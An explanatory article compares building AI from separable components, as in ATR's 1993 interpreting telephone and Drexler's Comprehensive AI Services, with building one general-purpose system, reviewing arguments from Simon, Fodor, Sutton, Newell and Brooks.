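# Modular and general-purpose AI: replacing one cognitive component or building a general system

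## What it means to replace one part of a thinking process

Modular AI and general-purpose AI are two approaches to building artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do work otherwise requiring human thought. In the modular approach, engineers divide a thinking process into separate jobs and build a system for one of them, or build several systems and join them. In the general-purpose approach, they build one system that can do many kinds of task, including tasks they did not list in advance. Researchers disagree about which approach is easier to carry out and which produces more capable systems, and some doubt that the two differ in kind.

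### An interpreter on a phone call

Suppose a Japanese speaker and an English speaker talk by phone through an interpreter. When the Japanese caller speaks, the interpreter has to recognise the words, find an English sentence that means the same, and say it aloud.

An AI system could take over only the translating. The interpreter would still listen, read the English from a screen and speak it. *Built to assist, not replace* (Antonyan, 2026) describes a product that comes close to this, Intercall, which shows professional interpreters a live transcript and translation while they continue to interpret.

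Engineers could instead write a program for each of the three jobs and connect the programs. *Automatic Speech Translation at ATR* (Morimoto and Kurematsu, 1993) describes how ATR, a Japanese research laboratory, did this in the 1980s and early 1990s. On 28 January 1993, ATR linked its system by telephone to partners in the United States and Germany. A computer in Japan turned Japanese speech into Japanese text and then into English text. *Now, a Polyglot Phone Link* (Pollack, 1993) reports that the English text then went by phone line to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where another computer read it aloud. The callers could discuss very little besides registration for an international conference.

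Alternatively, a single model could do the whole job and many others. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announced GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model that answers speech with speech. The sample requests include a welcome speech in Japanese, a dinner menu and trivia questions. Developers used to combine separate tools for hearing, thinking and speaking, but the new model does all three in one loop, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Realtime Voice AI for Translation, Transcription, and Task Handling*.

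A *component* is a part of a larger process that does one identifiable job, whoever or whatever does it. The interpreter's translating is a component, and so is ATR's translation program. An *interface* is the content and form of what passes between a component and the rest of the system. Between Japan and Pittsburgh, it was a line of English text. A *module* is a component that works largely on its own and connects to the rest of the system only through a defined interface. A clear example is DecTalk, a commercial English speech synthesiser that ATR bought and plugged into its own system.

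*Component substitution* means replacing one component of a process with an AI system while the rest stays in place. The *host system* is the person, organisation, software or model in which the replacement happens. Within interpreting, only the interpreter with the screen is a case of component substitution, because ATR's chain and OpenAI's model both remove the interpreter.

### Strong ties inside, weak ties between

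Replacing one part of a thinking process is possible only if the process has parts that can be separated. Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and the computer simulation of thought, described a condition for this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system *nearly decomposable* when the interactions among its subsystems are "weak, but not negligible" and those within each subsystem are much stronger.

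His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Let *r*<sub>ij</sub> be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. The rate is large for neighbouring cubicles in one room, small for cubicles on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. In a table of these rates, with cubicles grouped by room, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below a small bound ε. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach nearly equal temperatures after several hours, though the rooms still differ. After several days the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

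Simon drew two general propositions from such systems. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building. The second proposition makes substitution possible. If a builder rearranged every cubicle in a room but the room as a whole still stored and leaked heat as before, the other rooms would warm and cool much as they did. Similarly, replacing a translation program with one that accepts the same text and returns the same sort of text should leave the rest of the system working much as before.

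How many systems count as nearly decomposable depends on how small ε has to be. Simon thought near-decomposability was common in nature and in organisations, but he allowed that people might largely fail to observe or understand complex systems without it, which would make it look more common than it is. He also noted an exception in economics, where consumption is strongly linked to most other parts of the economy. The commentary *Simon on complexity* (2013) argues that, in light of newer complexity theory, his picture of social systems is significantly incomplete.

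ATR's chain fits the "not negligible" half of the definition fairly well. Grammar alone often left the speech recogniser with several possible sentences, so ATR had it send a list of candidates. The language analyser at the start of the translation stage then used meaning as well as grammar to pick the most plausible one. An interface that passed on only the recogniser's best guess would have discarded the other candidates.

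### Fodor's stricter module

Psychologists and philosophers often use "module" in a narrower sense, from Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor listed nine features, including speed, automatic operation and a fixed place in the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), he counted a system as modular if it had most of them to an appreciable degree. Two of the nine features are relevant to AI.

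*Domain specificity* means that a system has a restricted subject matter, so it answers only a narrow range of questions. *Informational encapsulation* means that, while processing an input, the system can use only that input and its own private store of information. The usual illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, so the viewer's knowledge evidently does not affect the process that produces the illusion. Fodor treated encapsulation as more or less essential to a module. He thought that perception and language had it and that central thought, which forms beliefs, did not.

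A system can be domain specific without being encapsulated, and vice versa. A program that translates only conference enquiries, but searches both callers' email for context, is domain specific and unencapsulated. A general model that receives one line of text and cannot look up anything else is nearly encapsulated, but not domain specific.

Human speech recognition may not meet Fodor's standard for a module. In a 1970 experiment, a cough replaced the first sound of a word, leaving "*eel". Listeners heard "wheel" when the sentence ended in "axle" and "peel" when it ended in "orange". The meaning of the sentence seems to have affected which sound they heard. If so, the interpreter's speech recognition is a component, because it is an identifiable job, but it is not a module in Fodor's sense.

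Later writers relaxed Fodor's definition. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argues that the whole mind is modular, allows a module to use some outside information, but not all of it. Computer scientists require even less. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* defines modularity as the extent to which a system divides into interacting modules that people can understand separately, without mentioning subject matter. An engineer can therefore use a general-purpose model as a module, which would be odd under Fodor's definition.

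### Made of parts, or wide in range

A system is modular if it consists of parts, and general if it can do many kinds of task. Real systems can have both properties, only one of them, or neither. Much confusion comes from treating the two terms as opposites.

| | Narrow range of tasks | Wide range of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Modular** | ATR's interpreting telephone of 1993 | A voice assistant that joins GPT-Realtime-2 to outside tools |
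| **Unitary** | Google's speech-to-speech translation model of 2025 | GPT-Realtime-2 by itself |

ATR's system had to be narrow. With a vocabulary of about 700 words, enough for 12 test dialogues, it correctly recognised and translated more than 90 per cent of utterances. Morimoto and Kurematsu report that the figure was about 63 per cent for a version with about 1,500 words, mainly because the translation stage produced more ambiguity.

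A unitary system can still have a narrow range. *Real-time speech-to-speech translation* (Misiunas and Ablavatski, 2025) describes a Google model that only translates, turning speech in one language directly into speech in another, in the original speaker's voice, with a delay of about two seconds. Google's newer translation model also performs only this one task, although it detects more than 70 languages and belongs to Gemini, the company's general-purpose family. The specification in Google's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* (2026) lists web search, code execution and calls to other software as unsupported.

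GPT-Realtime-2 appears twice in the table because its classification depends on whether its tools count as part of the system. Without them, it is a single model. But OpenAI also describes it calling several tools at once, for instance to check a calendar while the conversation continues, and the model and its tools together form a modular system that can handle a wide range of tasks.

A system can also be more or less unitary. Google's engineers made the training data for their single translation model by running recordings through separate programs for speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis, so building the model still depended on the older chain of parts. Misiunas and Ablavatski describe the version in Google Meet, the company's video-call service, as end-to-end, meaning that one model turns incoming speech into outgoing speech. But in heise online's *Google Real-Time Translator*,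 Google's product director Niklas Blum says the company used specialised models for translation and Gemini to generate the speech. By his account, this narrow product uses a general-purpose model for one of its tasks.

### Where the replacement happens

How much people know about the interface between a component and its host system depends on the host. In a software pipeline, engineers wrote the interface down. ATR had kept its linguistic rules separate from the programs that used them, so to add German, the laboratory wrote new rules only for converting Japanese into German and for generating German sentences. It reused the Japanese analysis unchanged and built the new system in very little time.

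What counts as one component also depends on the larger system it belongs to. For a telephone company, an entire interpreter is one part of a call. In February 2026, T-Mobile began testing translation inside its own network, as MacRumors reported in *T-Mobile Launches Beta for Free Real-Time Call Translation on Any Phone* (2026). A caller enters a short code to use the feature, which works even on a flip phone or when the other person is on a landline.

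When an AI component assists a person at work, it can affect the result only if that person pays attention to its output. *KUDO Interpreter Assist* (2022) discusses tools that use speech recognition to show an interpreter difficult terms, numbers and names during a speech, and the interpreter decides whether to look at them. Working with a person also lets engineers start with a wide range of tasks. Frederking (1999) describes the Diplomat translation project, which began with broad coverage and human help and aimed to remove the help step by step. Earlier projects had begun with full automation in a small domain and tried to widen it.

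Nobody designed the interfaces between the parts of a brain. The review *Memory Prosthesis* describes an experiment in which researchers chemically damaged the link between two areas of the hippocampus in rats, which the brain needs to form new long-term memories. They bridged the gap with a chip that recorded nerve signals on the near side, predicted from earlier recordings what the far side should receive, and stimulated the cells there to match. Rats with the chip succeeded at a trained memory task over 90 per cent of the time, compared with less than half the time for rats with the damage and no chip. A cochlear implant has the outside world on one side, but this device has brain tissue on both, so it must work entirely with the brain's internal signals, as *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* points out. The rat result is striking,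 but it concerns one link and one task, and *Advances in neuroprostheses* still describes memory implants as largely exploratory.

A trained model mixes these cases. Its designers know where one layer ends and the next begins, but training determined what the numbers passing between them mean. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) replaces the image-processing part of models that control robots. It keeps the language part, the action part and the new image part frozen, and trains only a small adapter that converts the new part's output into a form the rest can use. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) replaces a whole network piece by piece, training each new piece to reproduce the internal signals of the original, and then retrains the whole network on the final task. Because that last step changes the rest of the network too, the method is not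 component substitution in the strict sense.

### A substitute that does no thinking

A component is defined by its job, so its replacement can do that job without thinking. *Automated intelligence is not AI* (Grace, 2020) gives household examples. Someone toasting bread at a fire has to watch it and judge when it is done, whereas a toaster holds the bread at the right distance from a predictable heat source for the right time. A self-cleaning oven gets very hot, so nobody has to identify what is stuck to it and plan how to get it off. A tin mould for chocolate rabbits replaces a carver's knowledge of what a rabbit looks like. An orange juice dispenser doesn't have to judge where the glass is, because the glass can press the button only from roughly the right place.

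Grace's explanation is that flexible intelligence suits a problem that comes up now and then, since people already have it. When the same problem keeps coming up, it can be worth building an inflexible tool that happens to fit. British Telecom's experimental telephone interpreting system of 1987 was close to such a tool, as it relied on fixed phrases, much like a phrase book.

None of Grace's devices is an AI system, so they fall outside component substitution as defined above. They do illustrate that a machine doing a step that once took thought doesn't show that the machine thinks. The juice dispenser works because its designer fixed where the glass must stand, so that part of its surroundings had to change.

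Some researchers favour replacing one component at a time, arguing that a single job is easier to specify, test and correct than the whole of thought. Others argue that thinking draws on knowledge from every domain, so they expect one system trained on many tasks to outperform a collection of specialists. A third group thinks the two approaches differ only in degree, since a modular system can contain general models and a general model can contain parts.

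## The case for building AI part by part

People who favour building AI in parts claim that a large enough set of specialised systems could do everything anyone wants from AI, and would be easier to build than one system with the same abilities. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer first known for his work on nanotechnology, developed both claims at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he calls his proposal Comprehensive AI Services.

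### General ability from a collection of services

A *service* is an AI system that performs a task for a person or another system. Rohin Shah's summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, specifies that a service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A program that translates a book would count, because it takes in a text, uses a limited amount of computing power, returns the translation and stops. A system with the standing goal of making as much money as possible would not count, because nothing it did could complete the task.

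A limited task can require wide knowledge. A translator of chemistry textbooks does better with some chemistry, and Drexler would like a translation service to include knowledge of history, psychology and engineering too. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) describes such a system as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another, however much knowledge of the world it contains. His services are therefore narrow in what they do, but they can still be large and expensive to train.

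Drexler treats the development of these services as a further set of services. Developers interpret a request, propose a design, train and test the system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. If AI can take over human tasks one at a time, it can take over these too. When Drexler gave his talk, programs could already design parts of neural networks better than human designers could. Automating development this way would speed up the improvement of AI without any system having to rewrite itself, and a finished translation service would not include any software for developing AI.

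Drexler pictures AI services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks, with similar tasks close together. A request goes to the service whose tile it lands on or, if it lands in a gap, to a second layer of services that train new ones on demand. The tiles in this second layer are larger, but using one for the first time is slow and takes data and computing power. Below them is a third layer of research systems that search for new network designs, training methods and data sets. The collection is general because every request lands on a tile in some layer, although no single service can do everything. Drexler says in his talk that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), the usual name for a single system with human-level range.

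Drexler also suggests how requests might find their services. Neural networks represent sentences, pictures and products as long lists of numbers, and training places similar things near each other. If developers trained tasks and services to share one such space, software could send each request to the nearest service. Drexler cites a search method that the retailer Alibaba uses to recommend products. It finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million such lists in milliseconds. This is good evidence that the lookup is fast, but weaker evidence that the nearest service would do the job well, and a bad medical referral does much more harm than a bad product recommendation.

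The idea is most open to doubt at the lowest layer. A service that can develop any other service must understand requests in every field and choose methods for all of them, which sounds much like a general-purpose system. Drexler expects it to delegate to narrower services and coordinate them. His claim that parts are sufficient therefore requires that invention, as well as translation, can be divided among them.

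### Five premises about ease

Even if a collection of services could do everything, it might be no easier to build than a single system. The claim that it is easier depends on five premises about the component a builder wants to replace, and each premise is false for some kinds of task.

The builder must first be able to specify the task. This is fairly simple for translation, where text goes in and text with the same meaning comes out. Drexler contrasts this with training one system on everything. He asks what the reward would be for a system that had to learn organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and he doubts that the idea is coherent. Large language models have weakened this contrast. Their developers train one model on text about nearly every subject with a simple objective, which is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Monotropic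 Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026), which favours specialists, objects that this teaches a model what people typically write, which may not be true. The objection is a fair one about reliability, but it assumes that a single objective can cover many subjects.

Specification fails for tasks that consist mostly of deciding what to aim for. One of Drexler's examples is military strategy, where a commander must weigh the effect on an opponent against civilian deaths and international opinion. He would have the AI system offer several plans with different trade-offs and let the commander choose. This is sensible, but the commander still has to do the part of the task that nobody could specify.

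Data and feedback must also be available. Driving is a favourable case because cars can pool their experience. A fleet of *N* cars gathers experience *N* times as fast as one car, and the training cost per car falls to 1/*N* of the total. If developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, a given car also has at most about a 1/*N* chance of being the one to encounter it. Engineering calculation can be even more favourable, because software can generate the training data. Leitão Filho and colleagues trained a small language model, Mini-Enedina, to analyse how beams bend under load, using as many examples as they wanted from physics software. They report a perplexity of 1.08, where 1 would mean perfect prediction of the text. However, perplexity doesn't measure how many calculations are correct, and the physics software can already do the task.

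There is little data on rare or new events. In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past cases, and they may be poor guides to the next one. Dai said a general-purpose reasoner might manage it but could also replace many of the narrow services. Shah replied that he could not really explain how to build the service, but he expected AI to handle increasingly complex tasks because it has progressed that way so far. If Dai is right, building part by part will go fastest on tasks with plentiful records, which may not be the tasks where people most need help.

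The third premise gives component substitution an advantage over building a wholly new system, because the old part is still there and the builder can run both parts on the same inputs and compare the results. For example, an agency could give 1,000 recorded calls to its interpreters and to a translation program, and ask bilingual judges to score both. Drexler adds that separate components allow competing versions to check one another. The comparison is much harder when a component's actions change what happens next. If a new driving system brakes where the old one swerved, the rest of the recorded journey no longer applies. The comparison also fails for advice whose results take decades to appear. Once the new part is better than the old one, disagreement between them is no longer a sign of error, and few professions have a measure of success as clear as winning at chess.

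Engineers must be able to trace a fault to the part that caused it. Services exchange information through defined channels, as Shah points out, so an engineer can see what each one received even if its internal workings are opaque. In ATR's interpreting telephone, a wrong word in the Japanese text would have pointed to the speech recogniser. But if the recogniser had ranked the right sentence second in its list of candidates and the language analyser had chosen the first, both parts would have contributed to the mistake. Drexler himself warns that coupled services might develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, which a test of any one service could easily miss. Tracing is even harder when developers train several parts together on the final result, because the parts may no longer do jobs that a person can name.

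Finally, the argument assumes that a builder can upgrade one part without changing the others. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) reviews evidence that this can work inside neural networks. If engineers freeze a trained network and add a new module with its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), training on the new task cannot damage the old skills, because the original parameters stay fixed. The assumption fails when an improvement requires the parts to exchange new kinds of information. For example, a speech recogniser that learned to detect sarcasm would not help a translator that receives only words.

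All five premises hold reasonably well for speech recognition and translation, but hardly any hold for long-range strategy. Even a component that is easy to build can perform worse than a larger system. Shah accepts that structured systems tend to arrive sooner and need less computing power, but he expects a single system to do better at most tasks once someone can build it, because end-to-end training has already outperformed structured designs in computer vision and language.

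Drexler replies that skills learned in depth carry over to new settings. Children rarely chase balls into the road, so a system trained only on driving might not expect it. They often chase balls in playgrounds, however, and a separate model of human behaviour could supply the missing knowledge. The example is a good argument against training on driving alone, but it does not favour separate services over one model trained on roads, playgrounds and much else. Drexler revisited his proposal four years later, after large language models had arrived.

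### Why scarcity might favour specialists

More recently, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that because resources are limited, AI researchers should stop treating generality as their goal. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern computer vision, is one of the paper's four authors.

They begin by arguing that human intelligence is not general. People find chess harder than walking or seeing because evolution did not prepare them for it. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest human chess player, is good only by human standards, since ordinary computers play far better. Most people also cannot navigate by echo the way bats can. In their view, people call themselves general because they define generality by what people can do.

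The chess example confuses skill with generality. Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit on how well people play chess. Generality concerns how many kinds of task a system can do at all, and a person who plays mediocre chess, cooks and repairs a bicycle has a wide range. Echolocation is a better example of a limit on generality because it lies outside that range.

Another argument for specialization is that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at those. Biologists describe a similar trade-off in species, where adaptation to one habitat often reduces performance in another. The paper also cites *negative transfer*, in which learning one task makes a system worse at another. This can happen when two tasks compete for a network's limited capacity, or when they push the same parameters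 in opposite directions during training. The paper argues that a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will probably fold proteins less well than a specialist such as AlphaFold.

How much a specialist gains depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 10 units of training, 6 of them on knowledge that all ten share. Ten separate specialists need 100 units. One system that learns the shared material once needs 6 + 10 × 4 = 46 units, which leaves 54 units for overcoming any interference between tasks. If the tasks share nothing, the single system saves no training and still has to overcome any interference. Leitão Filho and colleagues state the specialist's advantage formally and say that it assumes sufficiently independent domains. Proteins and laundry may be close to independent, but translation and summarising surely are not.

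Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning one task can help a system with related tasks. They also make an exception for a system that specialises internally, for example by sending each input to a different group of parameters. This exception is large, because it would cover a single general-purpose product that predicts how proteins fold and also folds laundry, provided it keeps the two skills separate internally. They accept Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods which exploit growing computing power tend to beat built-in expertise, but hold that a system can need less built-in expertise about proteins and still gain from working only on proteins.

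In place of AGI, they propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns something new rather than by a list of skills, because the list of possible skills never ends. They favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, for example by predicting hidden parts of it. They also favour world models, which predict how a situation will change.

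This goal is closer to generality than the argument for it implies. A system that can learn any human task has a very wide range by ordinary standards, and self-supervised learning is meant to give it generic knowledge before it specialises. Supporters of the part-by-part approach disagree with supporters of general systems mainly about the finished product, which they think should be a specialist.

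Learning speed is also hard to measure. A system that learns Portuguese in an hour may already have known Spanish. François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, which the authors call the most similar to their own, accounts for prior knowledge and experience, but their stated metric is speed. Someone must also choose the new tasks for the test, and the authors don't say how to decide which ones are useful.

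### Hassabis's objection

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis holds that the human brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, meaning that the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Universal intelligence is a stronger notion, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments.

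The paper's answer is that people have neither kind. It expresses doubt that the brain is even approximately equivalent to a Turing machine. Even if it is, the paper argues, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

Each side has a point, but neither settles which kind of AI to build. A very simple computer could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, so this property does not explain what is special about a brain. The opposing argument does not separate specialists from generalists, because every physical system is narrow when measured against all possible problems, including a general-purpose AI model that can do every job in the economy. A comparison between the two has to use the problems that people want solved.

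### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues and Salatiello both support their case with the No Free Lunch theorem. The mathematician David Wolpert proved versions of it in the 1990s, the best known with William Macready in 1997. Their version concerns algorithms that search for a good solution by trying one option after another without repeating any. Let *f* be a function that gives each option a score, and let *d* be the sequence of scores an algorithm has seen after *m* tries. For any two algorithms *a* and *b*,

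Σ<sub>f</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where the sum runs over every possible function from a finite set of options to a finite set of scores. If all functions count equally, any sequence of scores is as likely under one algorithm as under the other. On average, then, no algorithm does better than any other, and that includes random search.

A version of the theorem for prediction is easy to check by hand. Suppose each day is either wet or dry, and a forecaster who has seen Monday and Tuesday must predict Wednesday. There are eight possible three-day sequences. One forecaster always predicts that Wednesday will match Tuesday, and another always predicts that it will differ. Each is right in exactly four of the eight sequences, as is any other fixed rule. But if the local weather comes in long spells, so that all three days are wet or all three are dry,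 the first forecaster is always right and the second is always wrong. The theorem still holds, but the average over all eight sequences no longer helps in choosing a forecaster, because only two of those sequences occur.

Nearly all the functions the theorem averages over have no short description and no pattern to learn. For example, there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, strings of 20 bits, and so 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible sets of yes-or-no answers to them. Descriptions of up to 1,000 bits can pick out fewer than 2<sup>1,001</sup> of these sets of answers. Real problems resemble the long spells because they come from a world in which objects persist, nearby places tend to be alike and the same physical laws apply everywhere. A single learner whose assumptions fit that world could do well on many such problems.

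The theorem does count against a definition of AGI that requires the best performance on every problem, and Goldfeder and colleagues use it for that purpose. They also restate it as a claim about finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks, but that is a separate argument, because the theorem does not involve energy or capacity. The theorem does not favour specialists either, because a system specialised for proteins has the same average performance over all possible problems as any other system.

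Salatiello infers from the theorem that researchers should build problem-specific modules instead of monolithic systems. This doesn't follow either, for the same reason. He also notes that the steady gains from larger models and data sets seem to contradict the theorem, but they need not, because those models learn from text and images that people produced in a structured world.

### The argument from brains

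Salatiello's second argument, which does not depend on the theorem, is that AI should be more modular if modularity helps explain the brain's efficiency. Brains are modular at several scales, from single neurons to large networks of regions, and they learn from far less data than AI models do. Reading the training data of a recent language model would take a person between 5,000 and 50,000 years. Brains also use less energy. Salatiello cites an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. A human brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.15 megawatt-hours in 18 years, roughly a four-hundredth as much.

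The gap is real, but the comparison overstates the brain's advantage. It counts 18 years of energy use and leaves out evolution, although Salatiello also cites work on the genome as a compressed record of what evolution learned. Drexler stresses that developers can copy a trained model at little cost and spread the expense over every copy, whereas each child has to learn arithmetic from scratch. Brains also differ from AI models in many ways besides modularity, so their efficiency may have other causes.

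The mathematical evidence for dividing a problem is stronger. Some functions of eight variables combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. According to a 2017 result by Tomaso Poggio and colleagues, which Salatiello reviews, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε<sup>−8/m</sup> units to approximate such a function to within an error of ε, where *m* is the function's smoothness. A deep network whose layers follow the same pairings needs on the order of 7ε<sup>−2/m</sup>. With ε = 0.1 and *m* = 2, and ignoring constant factors, the first network needs 10,000 units and the second needs 70.

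This large saving comes from solving small problems and combining the answers. But ordinary deep networks have layers, so a general-purpose model can achieve it too. Many of Salatiello's other examples of modularity also come from inside general-purpose systems. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, for instance, a routing program sends each piece of text to a few of many small sub-networks. Salatiello could therefore be right about the value of modules even if one product ends up doing every task.

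His review also describes experiments relevant to the claim that parts are easier. Modular networks learn to combine old skills in new ways, but only when the designers know how the task divides and assign the modules accordingly. When nobody knows the task's structure, which is closer to most real settings, the modules often fail to specialise and show no consistent advantage. Modules that handle several related subtasks can also do better than a separate module for each subtask.

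Salatiello proposes dividing AI models into parts the way neuroscience divides the brain. The brain has distinct systems for memory and language, and language models that look things up in a separate store make fewer false statements than those without one. There is also growing evidence that the brain handles language and thought in different systems, but Salatiello says it is still an open question whether an AI model would reason better with a separate module for thought.

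## The case for one general-purpose system

People who expect general-purpose systems to overtake specialised ones often agree that the specialised ones will come first. Richard Ngo, who discussed Drexler's proposal with him several times, takes this view in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a post on the blog Thinking Complete. He finds it plausible that services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that can do nearly all of them. For example, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do. Ngo still expects single systems to overtake collections of services later. Several arguments support that expectation, though not all of them are arguments for generality.

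### Computing power and built-in knowledge

In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computing power eventually do best, by a large margin. He writes that two such methods, learning and search (exploring many possible moves or answers), seem to keep improving however much computing power they get.

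The lesson is bitter because building in human knowledge works at first. Researchers usually plan as though computing power will stay the same, which would make expert knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. Suppose such knowledge lets a program match a rival that needs ten times as much computing, and the price of computing halves every two years. After about six and a half years, the rival costs no more to run than the expert-built program did at the start. But the expert-built program can use cheaper computing too, so the rival isn't yet ahead. Sutton's argument therefore also depends on the claim that built-in knowledge complicates a method and makes it worse at using extra computing power, so progress levels off.

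He supports this with cases from four fields. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Search also succeeded in computer Go 20 years later, when programs combined it with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical methods that did much more computation beat entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes (the sounds that distinguish one word from another) and the human vocal tract. Early vision researchers wrote programs to detect edges or simple shapes, whereas modern networks learn most of what to detect.

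Designers also build in the way a task is divided. A speech recogniser that identifies phonemes first and words second follows its designers' theory of hearing. If the theory leaves something out, the phoneme stage discards information that the word stage could have used, and training the word stage cannot recover it. A network that learns to turn sound directly into text has no such fixed boundary. On this reading, Sutton's lesson implies that systems trained end to end will overtake those divided by hand as computing gets cheaper.

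The lesson has less bearing on how many tasks one system should do. The 1997 chess program used a general method, but it ran on special hardware and played only chess. Sutton also acknowledges that modern vision networks keep a little built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. Convolution relies on the human insight that a cat on the left of a picture looks much like a cat on the right, and vision networks that use it still benefit from more computing power.

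Goldfeder and colleagues can therefore accept Sutton's lesson and still want a system that works only on proteins. They add that planning can be intractable in the worst case, but that an agent can avoid such cases by restricting the places and goals it deals with. A robot that works in one warehouse, for example, could rely on fixed aisles and a short list of errands. This is a good reply to the claim that Sutton showed one system should do everything, but it doesn't show that specialists will stay ahead. A general planner in the same warehouse could use the same regularities once it had learned them, and the extra computation needed to learn other tasks matters less as computing gets cheaper.

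### Parts that may not fit together

Another argument is that abilities studied or built separately may not fit together afterwards. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, raised this worry about psychology in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972), a commentary on symposium papers that he thought excellent. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were investigating, such as how people rotate shapes in their minds, and 24 either-or questions, such as whether people have one memory system or two. Researchers hoped to learn about the mind by settling one question after another, but Newell thought they hardly ever settled any. For example, people who hear a different series of items in each ear find it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to report them in pairs. Psychologists had published hundreds of papers on this over 18 years, yet a new explanation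 had just appeared in *Science*.

Newell blamed a missing piece that he called the *control structure*. In a programming language, this is the set of rules that determines which basic operation, such as addition or taking a logarithm, comes next. Someone who knows only the operations can't say what programs are possible. Similarly, a psychologist may know that people can store an item and compare two items, but not how they combine these steps in a given task. Another psychologist can then always explain the same result with a different combination.

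Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build models complete enough to carry out an experimental task, study one complex task such as chess in full, or write a single program that did many different experimental tasks and took in the instructions for each. Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) recounts that Newell spent much of his later career on the third of these. He called the program Soar, presented it as a unified theory of cognition, and worked on it until his death in 1992.

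Newell was criticizing a science, however, and he thought AI was doing better because new programs kept doing everything their predecessors did and more. One of his examples also shows that the results of separate studies can be combined. In 1969, Donald Dansereau modelled how people work out sums like 17 × 638 in their heads. His model had half a dozen or more unknown quantities, such as the time needed to move a number into memory, and he measured them in small independent experiments. The results fitted together because he had designed the whole model first. An engineer can likewise design a whole system before building its modules.

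In *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected on engineering grounds to dividing an intelligent system into separate information processors that pass descriptions of the world to one another. Teams that design these parts separately have to guess what the interfaces between them should be. A vision team might produce a list of objects with exact positions because it expects the planning team to want one, and the planning team might write a planner that needs that list. Both programs could pass their tests, but a real camera gives uncertain positions, and a robot crossing a room may only need to know which way is clear.

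Brooks instead built complete robots in small steps. He divided each robot into activities that ran in parallel. Each activity was connected directly to the world through sensing and movement, and had little connection to the others. The robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there are limits to what a creature can do without concepts. A robot might avoid a chair without having a concept of chairs, but it would probably need that concept to plan to borrow a chair from next door.

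Brooks's robots fit poorly with the case for general systems, because they were built from parts and could do only a narrow range of tasks. His point about imagined interfaces still holds despite Kirsh's objection, since it doesn't depend on doing without concepts. It counts most against building a whole mind from parts that nobody has yet tried together. It counts less against replacing one component, because the engineer can learn much of what the interface has to carry by studying the old one.

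### Beliefs that draw on everything

Jerry Fodor gave a reason why some thinking might have no good interfaces. His argument is about the *central systems*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* says form beliefs and make decisions.

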